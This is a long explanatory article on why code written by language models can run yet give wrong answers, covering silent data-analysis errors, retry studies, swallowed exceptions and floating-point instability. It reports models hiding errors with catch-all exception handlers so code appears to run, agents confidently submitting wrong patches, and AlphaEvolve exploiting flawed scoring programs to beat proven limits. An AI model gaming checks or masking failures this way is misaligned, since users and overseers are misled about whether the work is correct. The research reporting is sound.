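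A model can also give a wrong answer after its own program has produced the right one. Chen, Liu and colleagues show a case in which GPT-5 got a question wrong when answering in text. When prompted to use code, it wrote a program that produced the correct solution, but it still gave the same wrong answer as before.

### Which tasks gain

In the newer studies, code tends to help most on tasks that are close to pure computation. In the tests for *R1-Code-Interpreter*, an interpreter raised GPT-4o's score from 43.1% to 63.9% on a set of symbolic puzzles, and from 54.6% to 68.4% on a set of automatically generated ones. On tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, the collection that includes the date questions, it lowered the score from 87.3% to 85.9%. The untrained 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost ten points on those tasks when it got an interpreter, but after training it scored six points above its original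 result in text.

Running code helps little with geometry. Bai and colleagues found this in competition mathematics, and in 2024 GPT-4o did slightly worse on geometry with code than with text. Much of the work in a geometry problem is seeing which lines and angles matter, and the model has to turn the figure into equations before a program can start.

Broader comparisons have produced conflicting results about how general the benefit is. *Dissecting Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) introduced ReasonZoo, a test covering nine categories of reasoning, and found that models with tools consistently did better than models without them, in both mathematical and non-mathematical tasks. The models with tools also reached their results more efficiently.

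Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE-Bench*, found almost the opposite for mathematics. They ran eight systems with and without tools on three sets of 500 problems, for 24 comparisons. With tools, scores fell in 17 and rose in six. GPT-5.4 dropped from 68.4% to 60.0% on the hardest set, drawn from Omni-MATH, while GPT-5's score barely changed. The researchers conclude that code helps only if the model first turns the problem into a correct procedure.

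Training probably explains some of the disagreement. Without further training, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points from tools on the Omni-MATH problems in *TIDE-Bench*. The same model gained about 15 points on a similar set after Lin and Xu trained it to use Python. But training can't explain all of the disagreement, because Tool-Star, a system built to use several tools, also did worse on all three sets. The wording of the prompts may matter too, as it did in 2024.

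*Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* tests whether it helps a model to think longer before writing a program. When Qwen3-8B was about to stop reasoning and start coding, the researchers made it continue by inserting a word such as "let" or "check". Inserting "let" twice raised its score on optimization tasks from 20.0% to 23.2% and on mathematics from 28.9% to 30.1%. On spatial and search tasks, "let" lowered the score slightly and "check" raised it slightly, while logical tasks gained a little from both. "Wait" helped with none of these. The experiment didn't compare code with text, so it can't show that code itself is a poor fit for spatial, logical or search tasks.

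### Does a better model need code less?

Some evidence suggests that running code helps less as models get better at working in text, since a model that can already do a calculation reliably in words has nothing to gain from using code for it. PAL's advantage on grade-school problems shrank once OpenAI's models improved at working in prose. GPT-5.4 had the best text-only score of the eight systems tested on Omni-MATH, and its score fell the most when it was given tools.

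But a model that uses code less doesn't necessarily need it less. GPT-4o ran fewer programs than GPT-3.5 on the multiplication task and got more answers wrong. Strong models also differ in how readily they run code, as Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 did in Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' study.

A better model also writes better programs. Chen and colleagues (2024) gave five of their tasks to both GPT-4o and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On average, switching from text to code lowered GPT-4o's score from 41.2% to 36.6% but raised o1-preview's from 63.6% to 73.8%. Most of the difference came from two tasks. In box lifting, code took GPT-4o from 57% down to 30% and o1-preview from 56% up to 86%. In Game 24, GPT-4o fell from 23% to 5% while o1-preview rose from 69% to 82%. The researchers chose these five tasks because o1-preview still struggled with them, which left more room for code to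 help than an average task would.

So the claim holds for a fixed, fairly easy calculation, but not for tasks where the hard part was writing the program. Better models can do longer calculations in text, but Lin and Xu's argument about token budgets implies that some calculations will always be too long to fit in the budget unless the model writes a program. The risk of a wrong answer is greatest just below the point where a model switches to code. GPT-4o, for example, multiplied middle-sized numbers in text and got them wrong.

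## Programs that run but answer a different question

A model that writes a program to answer a question can still misinterpret the question. The program may then run without an error and correctly answer a different question from the one the user asked.

### Verification and validation

Software engineers check a program in two ways. In verification, they compare the program with its specification, an exact statement of what it is supposed to do. In validation, they compare the specification with what the user needs. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes the engineer Barry Boehm, who in 1984 expressed verification as the question "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?"

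Suppose the specification for the bakery problem is to add the returned loaves to the stock. The program with the minus sign prints 62 and fails verification, while the one with the plus sign prints 74 and passes. But if the grocery store had its six loaves on consignment, the right answer is 68. The specification then fails validation, and the program that follows it is wrong too.

A Python interpreter receives only the program and its data, so it can't check whether the program matches a specification or does what the user wanted. Running the program shows only whether the interpreter can carry out each instruction. That is enough to catch a program that crashes before printing a result, but not one that runs without errors and answers a different question.

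Users usually ask in ordinary words without writing a specification, and the model settles the details as it writes the code. For a question about data, those details include which source to use, which records to cover, what each field means and how to define the statistic, according to *Fail Loudly* (2026), which introduces an auditing system called RADAR.

*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives examples of queries that run without errors but are still wrong. In one, a model's description of its query excludes trial accounts, but the query includes them. The query fails verification because it doesn't match the description. In another, a model reports total revenue when the decision depends on revenue per customer. That query may correctly carry out the model's plan, but the plan uses the wrong measure. A model might also select patients by the date of a visit when the researcher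 needed the date of diagnosis.

### Most wrong analyses run

Crashes can account for a small share of an agent's wrong answers about data. *CODA-BENCH* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,009 questions, each with an average of 980 files to search, most of them irrelevant. GPT-5.5, running in the OpenHands agent framework, answered 59.7% correctly. The researchers classified a random sample of its failures by hand. In 44.0% the analysis code was wrong, and in 33.0% the agent hadn't found the right data. Misunderstandings of the question or the data made up 16.5%, and run-time failures such as crashes and timeouts made up the remaining 6.5%. For Kimi-K2.6, a weaker model, run-time failures made up 12.6%.

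These are the failures left at the end of a task. The agent had a chance to fix crashes before then, which probably helps explain why so few crashes remained.

Some questions leave out conditions that a person familiar with the data would apply anyway. A manager who asks for last month's sales probably expects the analyst to exclude cancelled orders. In *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026), missed conditions like this account for 32.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's wrong answers to questions about tables.

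### The Eurostat benchmark

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, publishes its figures through an interface that programs can query. Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, tested how often programs written by Claude Sonnet 5 retrieve the right figures. The model ran without its optional extended thinking before answering. It answered 30 questions about figures such as the gap between women's and men's unemployment rates or household consumption as a share of GDP. Every question named the dataset to use.

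Necula ran the questions under four conditions:

- **Task only.** The model received the question, the dataset's name and the required output format, and had one attempt.
- **Metadata.** It also received a card listing the dataset's dimensions, codes and units, and again had one attempt.
- **Metadata and error reports.** It had up to three attempts. If a program failed a safety check, crashed or printed output in an invalid format, the model received a short report of what had gone wrong.
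- **Metadata and plain retries.** It had up to three attempts, but after a failure it received the original request again, with no sign that anything had failed.

Three repetitions of each question gave 90 runs per condition and 360 in all. An answer counted as exactly correct only if the program ran and the dataset, filters, shape, values and unit were all right. A silent error was a program that ran and printed output in a valid format but got at least one of those five wrong.

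| Condition | Programs that ran | Exactly correct | Silent errors | Silent errors among programs that ran |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task only | 71 | 25 (27.8%) | 46 | 64.8% |
| Metadata | 69 | 46 (51.1%) | 23 | 33.3% |
| Metadata and error reports | 90 | 69 (76.7%) | 21 | 23.3% |
| Metadata and plain retries | 87 | 69 (76.7%) | 18 | 20.7% |

Silent errors are programs that ran but did not give the exact answer. With the task only, 71 programs ran and 25 gave the exact answer, so 46 of the 71 (64.8%) were silent errors. The percentage of exact answers is out of all 90 runs, which gives 27.8% (25 of 90). The two percentages in each row therefore add up to 100 only in the condition with error reports, where every program ran.

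The metadata nearly doubled the number of exact answers, but the number of programs that ran fell slightly, from 71 to 69. Someone who checked only whether the programs ran would have concluded that the metadata did nothing. Its main effect was to reduce the number of answers with wrong filters, the codes that select part of a dataset, from 39 to 4.

A program can get a plausible but wrong number from Eurostat's data in many ways. Necula mentions using the total population instead of the labour force, or GDP at current prices instead of GDP adjusted for inflation. The choice of unit can also cause errors, because a program can report a rise in unemployment from 4% to 5% as either one percentage point or 25%.

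The data format adds another risk because it stores a table as one long list. Suppose a table covers three countries and four years, and the list gives all four years for the first country, then all four for the second, and so on. Counting from 0, the second country's figure for the third year is at position 1 × 4 + 2 = 6. A program that mixes up the two dimensions calculates 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 and returns that country's figure for the fourth year instead.

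### What the retries fixed

A retry started only when a program failed visibly. If a program ran but returned the wrong figure, that figure became the answer.

With error reports, the model retried 20 of its 90 runs. All 20 ended with a program that ran, but only 14 gave an exact answer and six were silent errors. With plain retries, the model retried 15 runs, which produced ten exact answers, three silent errors and two programs that never passed the safety check. In total, the retries produced 24 exact answers and turned nine loud failures into silent errors. They did not change the 15 silent errors that each condition had produced on the first attempt.

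Both conditions with retries beat the metadata condition by 25.6 points, but only part of that gain came from the retries, which added 15.6 points with error reports and 11.1 without. The rest came from first attempts, which were exact in 55 runs with error reports, 59 with plain retries and 46 in the metadata condition. All three conditions used the same initial prompt, so the difference in first attempts is presumably luck.

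Necula found no benefit from telling the model what had gone wrong, as the score was 76.7% either way. A retry led to an exact answer 70% of the time with an error report and 67% of the time without one. In the metadata condition, 15 of the 21 visible failures happened because the program imported `sys`, a standard Python module that the safety check didn't allow. A model that imports `sys` on one attempt may well leave it out on the next, so asking again can work as well as explaining the problem.

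With only 30 questions, the data are compatible with an advantage of about 12 points either with or without error reports, so they don't show that the reports are useless. The reports also deliberately covered only crashes and formatting, not wrong filters or units. All 90 runs with reports ended in a program that ran, compared with 87 without, but an error on Anthropic's server caused one of the three failures.

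### The message or the second attempt?

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023) reported gains of up to 12% from showing a model its own errors on tasks that came with unit tests, which check that a program gives the right output for a given input. On database queries, which had no such tests, the gain was 2–3%. A unit test contains part of the specification, so it can reveal a wrong result as well as a crash.

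*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2024) examines how well Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 repair their own code. According to Necula, the gains were often modest once the computation used for repairs was counted. Olausson and colleagues suspected that the models were poor at diagnosing their own code. The gains were much larger when a stronger model wrote the feedback, and GPT-4 also did far better with feedback from people.

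A fair test of whether an error message helps compares retries that include the message with retries that don't. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, made this comparison on 378 short programming tasks, using three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder. Each model had up to eight retries. The table shows the share of tasks solved, grouped by what the model received after a failed test.

| Received after a failure | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
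| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original request only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Its failed program and the test results | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The test results gave the failing input, the expected output and the actual output, which is far more than Necula's reports contained. Yet models given these details did not do measurably better than when they were told only that their program had failed. The two smaller models did best when they never saw their failed program. Verma attributes this to models' tendency to stick to an earlier attempt when they can see it. They wrote a nearly identical program in 33–68% of retries when they saw the failed one, compared with 2–14% when they started afresh.

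In such a study, whether feedback appears to help depends on what it is compared with. The smallest model solved 56.6% of the tasks without any retries, so feedback seems to add 12.2 percentage points. But the model solved 6.1 percentage points fewer tasks with feedback than with the same number of fresh attempts.

Stronger models may make better use of errors. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared up to five successive repairs with five independent attempts and found that repair did at least as well for three of its four models. The exception was the model with 8 billion parameters. Repair also used 11% to 54% fewer tokens.

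Feedback sometimes helps for reasons other than identifying the fault. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, had a model write programs to control a simulated robot. The model recovered from 85.3% of 252 failures with feedback, and from 68.3% of the same failures with fresh attempts. But feedback taken from other failures worked about as well, and so did fixed advice on how to do the task. Feedback also sometimes did harm. On a task that required the robot to grip a nut by its rim, the feedback was to grip the centre, and the recovery rate fell.

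All these experiments had some way to tell that an attempt had failed. Verma's test program compared each output with that of a correct reference program, so a wrong result could start a retry. Someone with a new question about unemployment has no reference program, and if only crashes start a retry, a program that runs but gives a wrong result won't be retried. In *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent*, Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2025) checked an agent's analysis code against 173 tests written by data scientists. The agent passed 75.5% at first and 79.0% after up to five tries, with error messages whenever the code failed to run.

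### A scoring rule that nobody stated

The main Eurostat experiment was Necula's second run of the benchmark. In the first, a day earlier, the scoring program required each entry in a ranking to give its country under the label "code" and units to be in words, such as "million euro". Claude's instructions included neither rule. Claude often labelled the country "geo" and gave the unit as CP_MEUR, Eurostat's code for millions of euros, and the scoring program marked those answers wrong.

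With error reports, Claude's score rose from 53.3% under the incomplete instructions to 76.7% after Necula added the missing rules, a gain of 23.4 points. The gain was only 2.2 points with the task alone and 6.7 points with metadata.

Claude wrote new programs for the second run, so chance could explain some of the change. Necula therefore also rescored the original programs, accepting any label for the country. That raised the number of exact answers with error reports from 48 to 67 out of 90 (74.4%), so most of the gap came from the evaluator. The advantage of three attempts over one also became statistically significant after rescoring.

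The benchmark itself had a validation problem, because its scoring rules required something that its author didn't really want to measure. The same problem may affect some of the silent errors that remained. Of the 21 with error reports, nine had the wrong shape and six had the wrong unit. Someone who asked for a single number and received a list would notice, but the two answers with wrong filters would be much harder to spot.

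### Patches that are wrong every time

A coding agent can run programs freely while it works and still submit a fix for the wrong problem. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models from 2025 and early 2026 the same 50 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in open-source Python software. Each model tried each bug five times. The submission rate is the share of runs in which the model submitted a patch (a change to the code), and the resolution rate is the share in which the patch passed the project's tests.

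| Model | Submitted | Resolved | Share of submitted patches that worked | Bugs with five patches, all wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 67% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 71% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 18% | 33 |

GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, and more than half of its patches failed. For 19 of the 50 bugs, all five of its patches failed, which accounts for 95 of its 139 failed runs (68%). Gemini submitted the fewest patches, but they were slightly more likely to work than Claude's. When Gemini failed, it often submitted nothing. On one bug, it used up its 250 steps in all five runs by repeating the same search commands. This kind of failure wastes money but doesn't put bad code into anyone's software.

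One of the bugs was in Astropy, a library for astronomers. When a user added a certain kind of array to a table, Astropy silently converted it to another type, and the correct fix was to remove the four lines that did so. Claude thought the task was to keep the conversion and warn users about it, and spent 30 to 50 steps per run writing the warning. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way and finished in seven steps. Both models submitted a patch on every run, but none of the ten patches fixed the bug.

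Mehta tried two prompts to prevent such misreadings. Asking the model to explain the bug and state its plan before editing code left Claude's resolution rate at about 65% and raised GPT-5's only from 44.4% to 46.0%. Asking GPT-5 to write a failing test first left its rate nearly unchanged at 44.0%, though the number of bugs on which it submitted five wrong patches fell from 19 to 16. A model that has misread a bug report can easily write a test based on the same misreading, and its patch will then pass.

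In another experiment, Mehta fixed the bug before the agent started but still gave it the original bug report. The right response was to change nothing. All four models edited the correct code in 60–90% of their runs.

The study covers only Python and one simple agent framework, and the tests used to judge whether a patch works can be incomplete. Even with these limitations, GPT-5's 100% submission rate is not a useful measure of whether its patches worked.

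Sometimes an agent diagnoses the bug correctly but its edit never takes effect. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes a command meant to replace a piece of text in a file. If the text isn't there, the command changes nothing but still returns 0, the code for success. The agent then continues as if it had made the edit.

### Programs that hide their own errors

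When Python can't carry out an instruction, it raises an exception, which stops the program unless the program contains code to catch it. Catching an exception and carrying on as if nothing had happened is known as swallowing it. The bakery program that falls back on 0 when it can't read the number of returned loaves does so with these lines:

```python
try:
    loaves_returned = int(open("returns.txt").read())
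except Exception:
    loaves_returned = 0
```

Suppose the file contains "6 loaves" instead of "6". Python can't convert that text into a whole number, so it raises an exception. The `try` and `except` lines keep the exception from crashing the program, which prints 68 and returns the code for success. In Necula's experiment, a crash would have led to another attempt, but the 68 would have ended the run.

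A default of zero is reasonable if the bakery creates the file only on days when a store returns something, because a missing file then means there were no returns. But `except Exception` catches almost every kind of error, so this program treats an unreadable file the same as a missing one. It would be safer to catch only the missing-file error and let other errors stop the program.

A model that must rewrite its code until the code runs can do so by adding an `except` line, without fixing the fault. Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, suggests that training encourages this. People who rate a model's code tend to penalise a crash more than a wrong result, so the model may learn to avoid crashes at the expense of correctness.

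Parris tested whether AI-written code hides errors more often by running an automatic scanner on 955 files attributed to AI agents and 955 written by people, matched by programming language and size. The scanner found 263 problems with exception handling in the AI files and 185 in the human ones. The human files had more problems with unsupervised background tasks, 96 against 80, so the scanner didn't simply flag more problems of every kind in AI code.

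This supports the claim that AI-written code swallows more errors, but gives little evidence of why. The files came from different projects, and some of what the scanner flags is deliberate and harmless. Parris also didn't compare models before and after training on human ratings, which would test the explanation more directly.

Training can also reduce the habit. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-R²*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to produce reports, spreadsheets and other office documents, and examined its work on 220 tasks. After the model learned from worked examples, its document-writing code caught an exception and then ignored it or substituted a default in 4.1% of tasks. After reinforcement learning, this fell to 0.9%. The reward in that stage was based on a detailed marking scheme for the finished document, so simply producing a document could bring very little reward.

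More often, the model received an error and went straight on to write the document without fixing it. The reader of such a document sees no sign of the error. Before any of this training, the model did this in 55% of the cases where an error came up at that stage. The rate fell to 16% after the worked examples and 11% after reinforcement learning.

Pan and colleagues also describe a report on materials testing in which Gemini 2.5 Pro converted key measurements to NaN ("not a number"), which marks a missing value. The report's charts came out empty, which a reader would notice, but an average can hide the same problem. Pandas, the standard Python library for tables, skips NaN values by default, so if two of five hardness readings become NaN, the program prints the average of the other three without a warning.

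Swallowed errors can disable the checks meant to catch them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in a working agent system, describes an automated tool that added a validation step to eight scripts but omitted a line the step needed. The step raised an exception in all eight scripts, which caught it and skipped the validation, and every test still passed. In the same system, 67 other checks passed every time for months because they ran an empty program, which never fails. Their code was stored under a different label from the one the system read. The fault was discovered only when someone sabotaged a new check and it also passed.

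## Correct formulas that give inaccurate numbers

A program can translate the question correctly, run without suppressing any errors and still print a wrong number. Its formula is mathematically correct, but the computer keeps only a limited number of digits at each step, and some formulas magnify the resulting rounding errors.

*What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Goldberg, 1991) calls it surprising that many people consider floating-point arithmetic esoteric, because almost every programming language uses it.

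### Rounding and cancellation

Python normally stores a number with a decimal point in double precision, a 64-bit floating-point format. Like scientific notation, it keeps about 16 significant digits and a power that sets the position of the point. The gap between neighbouring numbers it can store grows with their size. The gap is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ near 1, about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ near 100 million, and 2 near 10¹⁶, so adding 1 to 10¹⁶ changes nothing.

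The rules come from the IEEE 754 standard, which Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023) survey in *Floating-point arithmetic*. By default, each addition, subtraction, multiplication, division or square root returns the available number closest to the exact result. The relative error of one operation is then at most about 10⁻¹⁶, so larger errors come from combining operations.

Take the equation x² − 10⁸x + 1 = 0. The textbook formula gives its two roots as (10⁸ ± √(10¹⁶ − 4)) / 2. This program calculates the small root in two ways:

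```python
from math import sqrt
b = 1e8
large = (b + sqrt(b*b - 4)) / 2
small = (b - sqrt(b*b - 4)) / 2
print(small)        # 7.450580596923828e-09
print(1 / large)    # 1e-08
```

The true small root is about 10⁻⁸, so the textbook formula's 7.45 × 10⁻⁹ is about a quarter too low. The program still prints 16 digits and exits with a success code.

The error starts when the computer rounds the square root. The true value is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ below 100 million. The closest double-precision numbers are 1.49 × 10⁻⁸ and 2.98 × 10⁻⁸ below 100 million, so the computer rounds to the first. The relative error is only 5 parts in 10¹⁷. The program then subtracts the square root from 100 million. The subtraction is exact, but it cancels the leading digits and leaves a result that is about a quarter too small because of the earlier rounding. Numerical analysts call this catastrophic cancellation.

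The remedy is to compute the large root first and divide 1 by it, which gives the small root to full accuracy because the two roots of this equation multiply to 1. The large root comes from an addition, so nothing cancels.

A quick test might not reveal the problem. For example, the textbook formula gives the exact roots, 1 and 2, for x² − 3x + 2 = 0. The numerical analyst Nick Higham notes in *What is Numerical Stability?* (2020) that some algorithms are stable for only some of the problems they can be applied to.

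### Forward error, backward error and condition number

*What Is Backward Error?* (Higham, 2020) defines two measures of error. The forward error is the distance between the computed answer and the true one, which is about 25% for 7.45 × 10⁻⁹. The backward error is the smallest change to the input that would make the computed answer exactly right. If only the constant term may change, it would have to be 0.745 instead of 1 for 7.45 × 10⁻⁹ to be the exact root, so the backward error is also about 25%.

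The condition number connects the two. It measures how much a problem magnifies a small relative change in its input. A small change Δx alters f(x) by about f′(x) · Δx, so for a function of one number the condition number is

κ = |x · f′(x) / f(x)|

The small root is very nearly the constant term divided by 10⁸. Raising the constant by 1% raises the root by 1%, so κ is about 1. Higham gives this rule of thumb:

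forward error ≲ condition number × backward error

The sign ≲ means "roughly at most". A good method keeps the backward error near 10⁻¹⁶, and with a condition number of 1 the forward error would be just as small. The textbook formula has a backward error of 25% on a problem that isn't sensitive, so the inaccuracy comes from the method.

The textbook formula loses accuracy when it subtracts the square root s from 10⁸. This step is extremely sensitive to rounding error, even though the problem itself is not. The same formula for κ gives the subtraction a condition number of s / (10⁸ − s), or about 5 × 10¹⁵. Multiplying that by the rounding error of 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ gives an error of 25%.

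### When the problem itself is sensitive

Sometimes no change of method helps. Consider these two equations:

x + y = 2
x + 1.0001y = 2.0001

The solution is x = 1, y = 1. If the last number is 2.0002 instead, the solution is x = 0, y = 2. Both solutions are exact. On a graph, the equations are two almost parallel lines, so a slight shift in one moves the crossing point a long way.

Changing 2.0001 to 2.0002 is a change of about 0.005%, but it changes each unknown by 100%, so the relative change is magnified about 20,000 times. The condition number of a system of linear equations with coefficients A is the size of A times the size of its inverse, as the course notes *Backward error and condition number of linear systems of equations* explain. Here it is about 40,000 if size is measured by the largest row sum. This is the worst-case magnification, which occurs when the two right-hand numbers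 move in opposite directions.

The table compares the examples. Its last column treats (0, 2) as an answer to the original pair of equations.

| | Small root, textbook formula | Small root, 1 ÷ large root | Two equations, answer (0, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Condition number | about 1 | about 1 | about 40,000 |
| Backward error | 25% | about 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.005% |
| Forward error | 25% | about 10⁻¹⁶ | 100% |

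A computer can solve the two equations to about 11 correct digits, even after rounding errors of 10⁻¹⁶ are magnified 40,000 times. But if 2.0001 is a measurement rounded to four decimal places, the true value could be anywhere from 2.00005 to 2.00015, and y could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. A program that reads 2.0001 from a table and prints y to many digits doesn't show this uncertainty.

### Can models find and repair unstable formulas?

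A model that writes numerical code needs to recognise when a formula is unstable. In *Assessing Large Language Models for Stabilizing Numerical Expressions in Scientific Software*, Nguyen, Sundararajah and Gulzar (2026) tested this ability in Claude Opus 4.8 and three less capable models: GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4.

In the first task, detection, the researchers took 21 routines from mathematical libraries and asked each model for inputs that would make the double-precision result differ as much as possible from one computed with far more digits. Each model received the error its best inputs had produced and could try again for up to an hour. The researchers also ran FPGen, a conventional tool that analyses a program's possible paths, on the same task.

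Nguyen and colleagues count nine routines on which the models found the larger error, nine on which FPGen did, and three on which they were about equal. The errors listed in the paper favor the models more than that count does. The best model clearly beat FPGen on nine routines and lost on seven, with little or no difference on the other five. But this compares the best of four models with a single tool. Some of the models' largest errors are also less dramatic than they look, because a relative error is the error divided by the true value and can become enormous when the true value is almost zero. Phi-4 reached about 10¹⁸ on one routine this way.

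Models did worse than FPGen on some of the simplest routines, such as multiplying two lists of numbers term by term and adding the results. These routines produce large errors only when the digits of the inputs cancel in a specific way.

In the second task, each model had to rewrite expressions so that they lost fewer digits but kept their meaning. The researchers built 2,037 expressions by plugging formulas from an existing benchmark into one another, partly so that the models wouldn't have seen them in training. Herbie, a conventional tool that searches for better versions of a formula, improved 93.7% of the expressions. The four models between them improved 67.2%, and Claude, the best of the four, improved 45.5%.

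However, at least one model improved 79 of the 129 expressions that Herbie couldn't. The models did well when the repair was a well-known identity. For example, if u is 10⁻⁸, double precision rounds cos u to 1, so 1 − cos u comes out as 0 when it should be about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. In one expression, Claude replaced 1 − cos u with 2 sin²(u/2), which is mathematically equal and involves no subtraction. Herbie's version kept the subtraction and was less accurate than the original.

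The models did badly on expressions with long constants. Each model improved between 8% and 22% of the 277 such expressions, while Herbie improved 88%. Models process a long constant as a string of fragments (12 in one of the paper's examples), and a single wrong digit changes its value.

### What the 46% counts

Some rewrites changed what the expression computes. In one, Phi-4 replaced y³ with |y³|, which gives a different result whenever y is negative. It also changed the threshold for switching between two formulas from about −1.5 × 10²⁹ to about −1.5 × 10⁸⁰.

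The paper's numbers don't support its abstract's claim that models produced expressions with a different meaning in "over 46% of cases" even when they preserved the structure. The 46% matches Claude's results without feedback from earlier attempts. Of 2,037 rewrites, 1,094 passed both of the researchers' checks and 943 (46.3%) didn't. But in 337 of those 943, Claude hadn't preserved the structure because it had dropped variables or conditions, and the paper doesn't account for another 16.

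Of the 1,684 rewrites that kept the structure, 590 (35%) failed the second check. The share was 39% for GPT-OSS, 74% for GPT-4o mini and 83% for Phi-4. So 46% is too high for the two stronger models and far too low for the other two.

Even the 35% may be inflated. The second check mostly compared the original and the rewrite at sample inputs. According to the paper, the researchers recomputed the true value with extra digits only when the gap was small. The two formulas for the small root of the quadratic equation are algebraically equal, but their results differ by a quarter in double precision. This kind of check could therefore reject a rewrite because it fixed a serious error. It could also pass a bad rewrite if no sample input fell where the two expressions differ.

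### Searches that exploit a scoring program

An inaccurate calculation is more dangerous when a system searches for high scores, because the search tends to find the inputs where the calculation is wrong. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, when they applied AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, to 67 mathematical problems. In AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites programs, a scoring program rates what they produce, and the best programs become the starting point for the next round.

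The first problem was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, relative to its total area. Mathematicians had already proved that the score for this overlap can't exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve kept exploiting the way the scoring program estimated areas by proposing highly irregular functions, which scored above that limit.

The paper doesn't describe these functions in detail, but a simple example shows how a correct formula can give an inaccurate number. Suppose a program estimates the area under a curve from its height at 100 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. If the curve has a very thin spike of height 1 at each of those points and is 0 everywhere else, the area under it is almost 0. The program reports an area of 1 because it measures the height only at the spikes.

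Georgiev and colleagues would now restrict the search to step functions with fixed step widths and bounded heights, an approach that worked on similar problems. The area under a step function is the sum of each step's height times its width, so the calculation can't miss anything between sample points.

In another case, every sample was accurate, but the scoring program joined them in a way that caused an error. The problem was to find the fewest triangles that a network of nodes and links can contain at each density of links. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 networks, each giving one point on a graph of triangles against links. The scoring program joined these points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. A smaller area counted as better.

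Where the true curve bulges upwards, a straight line between two points on the bulge passes below it. For instance, the area under the curve y = √x between 0 and 1 is 2/3, but the area under a straight line between its end points is only 1/2. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and its score beat the proven optimum. The researchers replaced the straight lines with a proven limit on how fast the curve can rise, and the search then converged on the right answer.

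In both cases a known limit gave the error away. With no such limit, a slightly inflated score could easily pass for a discovery.

Other scoring programs included safeguards. In a search for cylinders that all touch one another, the program required every contact to fall inside a box of fixed size, because nearly parallel cylinders could otherwise score well through numerical inaccuracies. In a problem about convex polygons, the program rejected any arrangement with two points too close together or three points almost in a line.

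A scoring program is a kind of specification, and it can be wrong in the same way as Necula's unstated rule about labels. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, leaves it to mathematicians to design scoring programs that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics".

### Higher precision

The simplest remedy is to carry more digits. Python's `decimal` module keeps 28 digits by default, enough for the textbook formula to give the small root correctly to at least 12 digits. Running a program at two precisions is also an easy test. If one run gives 7.45 × 10⁻⁹ and the other gives 1.00 × 10⁻⁸, at least one is wrong.

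Agreement between the two runs proves less. If u is 10⁻²⁰, cos u rounds to 1 with either 16 or 28 digits, so both runs give 0 for 1 − cos u, although the true value is about 5 × 10⁻⁴¹. Extra digits also can't make uncertain data, such as the measurement of 2.0001, more accurate.

Some questions, such as whether a point lies exactly on a line, need exact arithmetic because the slightest rounding can change the answer from yes to no. When Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve look for points and lines that meet as often as possible, they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines defined by fractions, which a computer can handle without rounding. Exact arithmetic takes longer, though. For another problem, they compared a fast scoring program that used floating-point arithmetic with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions.

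### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. After every operation, the computer rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the true result lies between them.

For the quadratic equation, the square root is less than 100 million by between 1.49 × 10⁻⁸ and 2.98 × 10⁻⁸. Subtracting it from 100 million and halving the result puts the small root between 7.45 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.49 × 10⁻⁸. The ordinary program printed the lower end of this interval as if it were accurate to 16 digits, but the interval is so wide that not even the first digit is certain. Dividing 1 by the large root instead gives an interval so narrow that about 15 digits are certain.

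Intervals can also represent uncertain data. If the last number in the pair of equations lies between 2.00005 and 2.00015, interval arithmetic gives a range of 0.5 to 1.5 for y.

Interval arithmetic can give bounds that are much wider than necessary. If x lies between 1 and 2, simple interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, because it treats the two copies of x as unrelated. In a long calculation, this can make the final interval too wide to be useful. The guarantee also covers only the formula in the program, so interval arithmetic would give a very tight bound around 62 for the bakery program with the wrong sign.

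A rigorous bound is usually weaker than an estimate. In one of Georgiev and colleagues' problems, AlphaEvolve looked for the largest solid object that can get around two corners in a three-dimensional corridor. The researchers estimate the volume of the best one at 1.84, but they could guarantee only 1.81, because they counted only the small cells of space that they had verified would stay inside the corridor all the way through.

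### Putting the answer back into the equation

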